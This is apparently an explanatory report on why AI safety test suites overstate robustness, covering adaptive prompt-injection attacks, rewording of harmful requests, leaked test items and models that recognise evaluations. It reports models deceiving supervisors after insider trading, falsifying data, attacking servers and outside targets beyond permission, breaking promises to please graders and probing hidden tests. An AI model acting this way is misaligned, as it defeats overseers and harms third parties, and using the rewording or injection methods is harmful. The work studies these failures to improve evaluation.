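The three defences built by training are the closest to the library's repair. Their developers trained models on a collection of attacks, and the models resisted those attacks but not the new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, but they tested only whether the protection extends to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. They did not try new attacks as modest as the stored ones, the comparison that would reveal a tuning gap. They also warn that their rates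 are not comparable across defences, and they aimed to learn whether each defence could be broken with any amount of effort.

### Two models and an undefended control

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more uniformly. It tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It ran five families of fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases, and six automated adaptive attackers on only 40 cases because running them on all 420 would have taken too many resources. For each defence, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the seven defences, the attack success rate on Qwen was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama the gap was 11.5 points.

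Part of each gap comes from the choice of cases. He and colleagues picked the 40 because the undefended model had already failed on them, so the adaptive attackers had easier targets.

Their full results allow a rough correction because they include each model with no added defence. The highest rate against undefended Qwen also rose, from 46.2 to 57.5 percent, and the highest rate against undefended Llama rose from 30.5 to 35.0 percent. Nobody could have fitted a defence to the old attacks in these cases, so the rises are likely due to better attacks or easier cases. These probably account for a good part of the rises in the defended systems too.

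The results are different when averaged over the attacks instead of taken from the worst one. Against undefended Qwen, the average success rate was 33.3 percent for fixed attacks and 32.1 percent for adaptive ones. Against the seven defences, the rates were 12.9 and 23.9 percent. Llama shows the same pattern, with 13.5 and 14.2 percent undefended, and 6.2 and 12.6 percent defended. Adaptive attacks were therefore about as successful as fixed ones against undefended models but about twice as successful against defended ones, which suggests that some of the protection was specific to the fixed attacks. This does not prove that the defences were tuned to those attacks, because an adaptive attacker looks for whatever a particular defence misses and would find gaps even in one whose designers had never seen AgentDojo.

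The gap also varied widely between defences. On Qwen, the highest rate against one of the simple prompt-based defences rose only from 25.5 percent to 27.5 percent, which is less than the 2.5 points that one of the 40 cases represents. The highest rate against PIGuard rose from 5.7 percent to 50 percent.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested PIGuard, along with nine other defences. Its automated attacker received only the success rate of each attempt and had six rounds to improve. The table shows how much PIGuard's results depended on the model behind the agent and on the attacker.

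| Model behind the agent | Tested by | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 3.1% (worst of five) | 35.0% (worst of six) |
| Qwen3-4B | He and colleagues | 5.7% (worst of five) | 50.0% (worst of six) |

Nasr and colleagues measured the 71 percent rate with an attacker who could see the filter's confidence score. Each of these figures holds for one attacker, one budget and one model, so none of them is PIGuard's true rate under adaptive attack.

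A low attack success rate on a fixed suite may also have nothing to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so almost any defence added to that model would get a near-perfect score.

The automated attacker had little success against CaMeL, ROPE and Progent, which restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise suspicious text. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded against Progent 7.7 percent of the time. Some of the researchers who ran this experiment also worked on ROPE. CaMeL reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet tested defences of this type with the independent and varied adaptive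 attacks that broke earlier ones.

### The same requests in other words

Rewording a stored request changes the test less than searching for a weakness in a particular system does. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reworded requests from three public sets: AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

They first counted near-duplicates in two of the sets, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical requests. More than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11 percent had one at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16 percent of its requests duplicated at 0.85.

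Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates in AdvBench, which cut the set from 520 requests to 207. If only those 207 are independent, a pass with no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.4 percent, rather than the 0.6 percent that 520 independent requests would give.

They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite every request to remove openly alarming language but keep the harmful aim. Ten models answered both versions, with one model replaced for StrongREJECT. The table gives the average attack success rates.

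| Set | Requests used | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Every model did much worse on the reworded requests. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest attack success rate on the reworded StrongREJECT requests, but even that rate rose from 1 percent to 74 percent. GPT-5.1 wrote this first round without seeing how the tested models replied, so these were still fixed attacks. When it could revise the attacks that failed, success rates reached 90 to 100 percent.

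GPT-5.1 also judged the responses, using a different rule for each version. An original request succeeded if the response was unsafe, while a reworded one succeeded only if the response was both unsafe with respect to the original aim and usable in practice. The second rule looks stricter, so the difference in rules probably did not create the gap.

It is less certain that the rewriting preserved the aim of each request. It changed the framing as well as the vocabulary, which could have made some requests milder, and a model that answers a milder request has not failed the original one. The judge was instructed to allow for this, but it was the same model that did the rewriting, so it may have missed its own errors.

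Golchin and Wetter also work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if developers decide the free public sets are inadequate and buy new data. A replication with a different judge would help check the results. Even if the judge was wrong about a third of the successes with reworded AdvBench prompts, the attack success rate would still be 58 percent.

Golchin and Wetter infer that models refuse these requests largely because of their alarming vocabulary, and that developers' private tests and safety training probably have the same weakness. The first inference fits the results well, but the second is more speculative. Both could be true even if nobody tuned a model to AdvBench, because alarming words are an easy sign of a bad request and a model could learn to rely on them from other training data.

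### A saturated test and a stronger attacker

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), says that fixed injection tests were saturated by mid-2025, meaning that their stored attacks no longer worked on leading models. Adaptive attacks broke defences again that autumn, and competitors in the Gray Swan Arena, a public red-teaming contest, found further weaknesses. By autumn 2026 the arena was also close to saturation. Attacks carried over from it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That figure covers only reused attacks, so it does not show how well the same people would do if they wrote new attacks for these models.

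Kurakin and colleagues built a set of 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading. A program counts an attack as successful only if the agent uses the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share what they learn and have up to 320 tries at each scenario.

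All seven models failed. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents, their attacks succeeded in 34 percent of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon itself, 90 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash. They succeeded in 99 percent against the other four models, which included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

The researchers then changed only the model that ran the attack. The next table shows how often it succeeded within 150 tries.

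| Attacking model | Against Gemini 3.7 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69% | 66% | 13% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have scored perfectly on a release gate that used any of the three weaker attackers, even though all three adapted to its replies. A model that resists one adaptive attacker may therefore still fail against a better one.

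An attacker that learns from earlier successes does better still. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting without any stored strategies. Its success rate was 65 percent when it could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next and 95 percent when it could.

These figures do not estimate harm in real products. In these runs, the Gemini models lacked the filters and other outside protections that Google normally adds. The goals were also harmless, and an agent that records an unwanted blood-pressure reading might still refuse to make an unwanted bank transfer. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model ignores stray instructions even when nothing about them looks dangerous.

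### Novelty, strength and kind

The new attacks in these experiments differed from the stored ones in up to three ways. They were novel, so the developers could not have trained on them. They were often stronger, because the attacker had more tries, had more information or was more capable. Many also had a different goal, style or route into the system. Only the part of the drop caused by novelty is a tuning gap.

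The comparison of attacking models shows that attack strength alone can produce a large drop, and the kind of attack seems able to do the same. *False Floors* (2026) reports that handcrafted injections delivered through a browser failed in all 140 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks delivered through skill files, which agents load to learn how to do a task, succeeded 50.5 percent of the time across five undefended models. The two results come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable, but testing the browser alone would have missed the more vulnerable route.

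When Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attacks succeeded in 7.5 percent of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and in 89 percent of the new ones. The two runs used different scenarios, and in the AgentDojo run Google's outside protections were switched on and the attacker had 25 tries instead of 150. A reader who saw only the percentages could easily mistake the effects of these differences for overfitting to AgentDojo.

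A training experiment by He and colleagues tests more directly how far a repair extends beyond the attacks used in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on stored attacks plus others written by an automated attacker, then tested it on attack families left out of the stored set. They emphasise one family on which the attack success rate rose from 25.7 percent to 30.7 percent. However, the average over all five families fell from 33.3 percent to 19.6 percent, and the rate for an adaptive search attack fell from 57.5 percent to 40 percent. The repair extended beyond its training examples, but most of the failures remained. The average probably overstates how well the repair generalised, because the automated attacker's output had converged on styles typical of two of the five test families.

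The variety of the training attacks seems to matter a lot. In another comparison by the same team, a model trained only on stored attacks failed 26 percent of the time on the held-out families and 50 percent under the search attack. For a model trained on a deliberately varied collection, the rates were 4.2 and 17.5 percent. The varied collection is part of a defence that He and colleagues are proposing, and they ran this comparison on one small model, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

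To isolate the effect of tuning, a tester would need matched fresh items, written with the same effort as the old ones and without feedback from the system. Running both sets on the pre-repair model also helps, in case the new items are harder. Suppose the library's chatbot fails 7 percent of the old prompts and 8 percent of the new ones before the repair, and 0.5 and 6 percent afterwards. The new prompts were already one point harder before the repair, so the tester can attribute 4.5 points of the final 5.5-point difference to tuning.

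Such a test would still not show how well the chatbot withstands an attacker who adapts to its defenses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that evaluators need both held-out attacks and new adaptive ones to tell whether a model has become more robust in general or has only learned to block particular attacks. Developers can also keep whole attackers out of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Whatever caused the drops, a pass on fixed attacks does not put an upper bound on failure under adaptive ones. A single system that passes the first test and fails the second is enough to show this, and Nasr and colleagues found several. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the suite, and an adaptive attacker can try other kinds.

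A good score on fixed attacks is not necessarily a bad sign, and it may still help in comparing systems. Among the seven defences that He and colleagues tested on Qwen, MetaSecAlign had the lowest worst-case attack success rate against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On Llama, however, PIGuard had the lowest rate against fixed attacks and the highest against adaptive ones.

### Known attacks and unskilled attackers

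Most people who misuse a chatbot lack a research team's computing budget. A model that resists old jailbreaks will stop someone who has copied one from a forum, so developers have good reason to test for that resistance. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but they grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found adaptive attacks far more effective than fixed ones, but credits modern safety training with largely fixing the well-documented vulnerabilities. For the library, a fixed suite may cover most of the risk, because a typical reader may ask for the murderer's name once or twice and then give up.

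Adaptive attacks also take resources that many attackers lack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that their best automated method succeeded 45 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B but only about 5 percent against GPT-5. Attacks they developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Reaching even 5 percent required access to GPT-5 and a capable model to write the attacks.

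This is hard to rely on because tools can make up for an attacker's lack of skill. Ma and colleagues have released their attack software with a library of ready-made injections so that others can test their defences. Their attacker runs on a commercial model that anyone can rent. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, switching to a better attacking model raised the success rate without any extra human ingenuity. As such tools spread, a suite of last year's attacks covers a smaller share of what an unskilled person can do.

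Scale also matters, especially for injections. If 100,000 agents read the same poisoned web page, an injection with a success rate of only 1 percent will still work on about 1,000 of them.

Protection against known attacks can also make agents less useful to ordinary users. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, partly because it removed harmless text that they needed.

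## Experiments on leaked test items and on models that recognise a test

A developer can fit a model to a suite without meaning to. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people also publish test questions. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A model can also score misleadingly well on questions that weren't in its training data, if it recognises a test and behaves better there than it would elsewhere.

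### How test items reach a model

Suppose the library publishes its 200 prompts so that other libraries can use them. A web crawler copies the page, and the developer of the next chatbot trains on the copy. The developer can prevent this simple kind of leak by searching the training data for the prompts and deleting them.

That search misses translated or paraphrased prompts. If people post translations of the suite and paraphrases of its best prompts, a model trained on those pages gets much the same practice, even though no sentence matches the original.

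Synthetic data is harder to trace. Developers often have a model write training examples by imitating a few samples. If the samples come from the library's suite, many of the new examples will closely resemble its items, and someone who later downloads the collection may not know where the examples came from. According to Wedd, in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, several open datasets for safety training contain AdvBench prompts paired with refusals.

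Test items also leak through the people who read them. The library's developer read 14 failed transcripts before repairing the chatbot. A developer who has read the failed prompts will tend to write training examples that resemble them, even without copying any, and filtering web text cannot prevent this.

Although a leak nearly always raises exam scores, a leaked prompt from an adversarial suite could also lower a model's score, because the prompt may come with a record of an earlier model misbehaving.

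### Rebuilt benchmarks

The cleanest way to measure how much reuse or leakage has inflated a score is to compare it with the score on new, matched items. Two well-known experiments did this with earlier generations of models.

In 2019 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name the object in a photograph. The team followed the original procedure as closely as it could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Each point gained on the old set came with more than one point on the new set, whereas gains should have carried over only in part if years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop. The models also finished in almost the same order on both sets. The team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. These models had not trained on the test photographs, so the experiment measured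 only the effect of developers reusing the set.

In 2024, Scale AI, a data-labelling company, created GSM1k to test for leakage. It had people write roughly 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match an older public set, GSM8k, in difficulty and number of steps. Some model families scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the first version of the results and up to 8 in a revised version. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems, a sign of having trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, though the relationship was loose.

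These results are more reassuring for comparing models' arithmetic than for a release gate. A model that solves 90 percent of the old problems and 87 percent of the new ones is still good at arithmetic. If the library's chatbot fails 0.5 percent of the old prompts and 3.5 percent of the new ones, the gap is also three points, but its failure rate on the new prompts is seven times as high and above the library's 2 percent mark. A stable ranking doesn't help either, because a gate compares each model with a fixed mark, not with other models.

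### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older collection, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. The company dropped it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

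One reason was that many faulty tasks remained. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. If an honest solver would fail all 82, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

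The other reason was leakage, which the bad tasks helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly when it was added to the software. A test that requires such an arbitrary detail is unfair to honest solvers, but it can help detect a model that has seen the answer, because the detail is hard to guess.

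OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to draw out details, while a judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5's questions might have given answers away, so a second judge checked the strong cases for this, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

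This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that training raised their scores. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. It did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall, or compare the old tasks with matched new ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, without citing leakage as a reason. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An audit then found 200 broken tasks using one method and 249 using another, about 30 percent of the set.

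A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70 percent, so the leading models must have passed some broken tasks too. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Others required details that the task description left out, which a model could guess or recall. The published figures don't separate these explanations, and a high score on such a set is hard to interpret even if nothing has leaked.

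### Leaked safety prompts

There is much less evidence on safety items, and the most striking result is the opposite of what one would expect. It comes from a published scenario in which a model trading shares is put under pressure and can profit from inside information. GPT-4 made the illegal trade and then deceived its supervisors about it. Researchers later rewrote the scenario in 200 ways, some much shorter or longer than the original and some nearly the same length, and ran each version 100 times on models of several generations.

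Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85 percent of runs with the scenario's original published wording and in about 1 percent with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 also did worse on the original and on versions close to it in length. If developers had trained these newer models to behave well on the published scenario, both should have done best on the original wording. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade, whatever the wording.

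The models may have read about the scenario together with accounts of GPT-4's misconduct, and repeated the behaviour described there. The experiment cannot confirm this. Versions of nearly the same length also produced more illegal trades, so memory of the exact words cannot be the whole cause, and a much shorter version may put less pressure on the model. With the older Llama 2, violations rose with length and the original did not stand out. If leakage is responsible, it made these models look worse than they are on this item, and a gate that relied on the item would give a false alarm.

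The scenario carried a canary string, a unique code that the publisher of a test puts in its files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. A canary string protects only the copies that contain it, and only from developers who search for it. Anyone who quotes the scenario in an article without the code creates a copy that the filter will miss. The unusual results on the original wording suggest that the scenario entered training data anyway, but they do not prove it or show how it happened. OpenAI recommends putting public tests behind a password as well as filtering strictly for canary strings.

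Wedd claims to have measured the more familiar effect, in which leakage makes a model look safer. He compared 59 AdvBench prompts with 60 private ones written in March 2026. Qwen3-8B complied with 15.3 percent of the AdvBench prompts and 98.3 percent of the private ones, and Wedd concludes that the model had memorised what AdvBench looks like.

The design is too weak to support that conclusion. The AdvBench prompts are short, direct requests, while the private ones are longer, involve robots and use more elaborate attacks. To estimate how much of the difference comes from harder prompts, Wedd uses a second model, whose gap is 33 points. This estimate works only if the harder prompts affect both models equally. A program scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases, and its agreement with a language-model judge was barely better than chance. The paper also reports two different attack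 success rates for one model on the private prompts, 88.1 and 56.7 percent. AdvBench may well have leaked into Qwen's training, but this comparison cannot show how much difference that made.

### How testers detect recognition

Fresh prompts solve leakage but do not prevent test recognition, because a model may detect that a situation is contrived even if it has never seen the prompt. For example, the library's chatbot might infer that it is being tested if it receives 200 requests in a row for a murderer's name, all in perfect grammar, because real readers seldom do this.

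Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers most often measure test recognition by having another model flag passages in this text about a test, a grader or a monitor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

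The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, gives newer figures. Apollo tested Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. OpenAI separately took records of its own staff's coding tasks and had Astra continue them from partway through, with another model imitating the software tools.

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated recognition |
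|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding tasks | A mix of models | 0.76% |

Replaying real work lowers the rate a great deal, but not to the level of the real work itself. OpenAI puts more trust in a different check, because the original records came from several models. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one original and one simulated by Astra, and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart.

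All the rates in the table depend on what a model writes down, which is not everything that affects its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during training. In situations designed to bring out an interest in the grader (the program that scores a model's answers), these versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent.

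Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Written reasoning may also become less reliable evidence of whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things there. If the next model mentions tests less often, it may be recognising fewer of them or only writing less about the ones it recognises.

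### Safety scores when recognition changes

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so to find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether behaviour changes too. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025 and found that models broke rules covertly less often when made aware of a test and more often when made unaware of it. Anthropic reported in the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has since suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so part of that reward had depended on its representation of the grader.

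A safety score can therefore overestimate how well a model will behave in deployment. OpenAI advises readers to treat tests on which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones. It calls any such reasoning "metagaming" and uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The monitor that separates the two relies on interpreting the chain of thought, so it cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

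Apollo's results show that a good score can be weak evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If the runs were independent, Astra's result would put its failure rate in similar situations below about 0.3 percent. But Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour across its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often said it was being tested and Apollo had little time for the tests.

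The simulated coding tasks offer some contrary evidence. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. If the improvement had come from the recognition that models stated, leaving those tasks out should have shrunk it. The models could still have recognised tests without saying so, and this could have contributed to the improvement.

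Recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour, either. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents worked on extremely hard hacking exercises while an easier prize was available on a server they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned that this server might be a trap, yet at maximum effort it made a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never attacked the server, and much of its reasoning about the test concerned whether the exercise was deliberately impossible.

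A model may even behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

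Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this is the case. It notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

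### Models that side with their grader

Some of this behaviour may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A library chatbot trained this way might learn to keep endings secret, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards secrecy, both versions behave identically, so no ordinary test can distinguish them.

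Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they change what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy reads that the grader wants behaviour A while the developer wants B. The other copy reads the reverse. If R is the share of runs in which a copy does A, the measure is

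gap = R(grader wants A, developer wants B) − R(grader wants B, developer wants A).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because a well-meaning model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume its developer shared it. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a model might take them for a test. When they tried putting them there, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

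The team first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

It then studied versions of o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it in 87 percent of runs after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and in 9 percent after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

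The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward. The documents also mentioned honesty often, which probably made both copies more honest in general. This complicates comparisons with the original rates but has less effect on the gap between them.

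The researchers found a similar trend in choices where nothing was at stake, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users or leadership, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The balance between the other parties changed much less. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

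The public version of o3 also had safety training, so these figures do not describe it. They do show a pressure that safety training has to overcome, and other models have shown signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the independent evaluator METR that GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its early submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests. METR also found in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test seemed to have acted mainly to learn how it was scored.

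A chatbot that has memorised 200 leaked prompts will do worse on 200 matched fresh ones, which reveals the tuning gap. A release gate has a harder problem with a chatbot that works out what the grader rewards, because it can pass the fresh prompts too and leave no gap. Its behaviour becomes unreliable when it sees no sign of a grader, or when the grader has a flaw it can exploit.

Training such a model on its failures may also fix less than it appears to, because the model may learn only that graders object to those particular things. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

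### Why varied training may favour the grader

The usual remedy for narrow learning is variety, and the varied collection of attacks that He and colleagues used gave much better results on new attack families than a fixed one. But variety may also encourage models to work out what the grader wants. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. If all the rounds use one kind of task, a trick that suits that task can earn reward in every round. If the developer splits them evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick can earn reward in only 100 rounds, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn it in all 10,000.

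*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training can make grader-directed reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line.

Apollo Research later published a more general treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The paper offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

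The o3 results fit this prediction but do not test it directly. The late version had trained for longer than the early one, and the experiment did not vary the range of tasks while holding the amount of training constant. A direct test would train several copies of a model for the same number of rounds, some on narrower sets of tasks and some on wider ones, and measure the gap in each copy.

The good results from training on varied attacks could mean that the model has learned to ignore planted instructions or that it has learned what graders of such tests reward, since either would make it resist new families of attack. Testing on more held-out attacks will not distinguish these explanations if the model can recognise every attack as a test. A tester would need to change what the model believes about its grader, or observe the model in ordinary work where nothing suggests that it is being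 graded.

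## What release documents and live traffic show

Large developers publish a system card with each major model, and OpenAI has kept some suites in its cards long enough for readers to follow them from use to retirement. These cards are the best public record of how safety suites age in use, but OpenAI trains the models, writes most of the tests and chooses which results to publish.

### From the standard set to the Production Benchmarks

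OpenAI's older suite, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, is a set of requests for content that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. A language model judges the replies, and the score is the share that break no policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the set as relatively saturated, since recent models had nearly perfect scores and it no longer registered small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results for it and report the Production Benchmarks instead, a harder set of conversations that resemble real use and usually have several rounds of messages.

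For a short time, OpenAI reported results on both sets. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same week, includes both, and three categories have the same name in each set. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Category | Set | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | Standard | 98.3 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Nonviolent crime | Production | 57.3 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
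| Violent crime | Standard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Violent crime | Production | 63.3 | 84.5 | 81.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Standard | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Production | 93.9 | 86.2 | 96.7 |

A gate set at 95 percent on the old suite would have passed all three models in every category. On the new suite, it would have passed only gpt-oss-120b, and only in the last category. The three models tied at 100 percent on the old questions about violent crime, but their scores on the new ones spanned 21 points.

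These drops are not tuning gaps, because OpenAI made the new conversations harder on purpose. A model that had never trained on anything like the old requests would probably have scored lower too.

### Building a suite from failures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find faults worth fixing, and it leaves room for scores to rise, but it also gives the next model an advantage unrelated to safety.

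Suppose the library tries 1,000 new prompts on its chatbot. The chatbot has a 2 percent chance of failing each of 900 prompts and a 50 percent chance of failing each of the other 100. One run should produce about 18 failures from the first group and 50 from the second, and the library makes these 68 prompts its new suite. If it reruns the suite on the unchanged chatbot, the chatbot should fail only about 25 prompts, because many of the original failures were bad luck. The pass rate would rise from 0 to about 63 percent.

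Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for extreme results that are partly due to chance tend to give less extreme results when tested again. The library can avoid the error by rerunning the old chatbot on the finished suite and using that score as the baseline. OpenAI's comparisons use the latest versions of its earlier models, which suggests that it reruns them.

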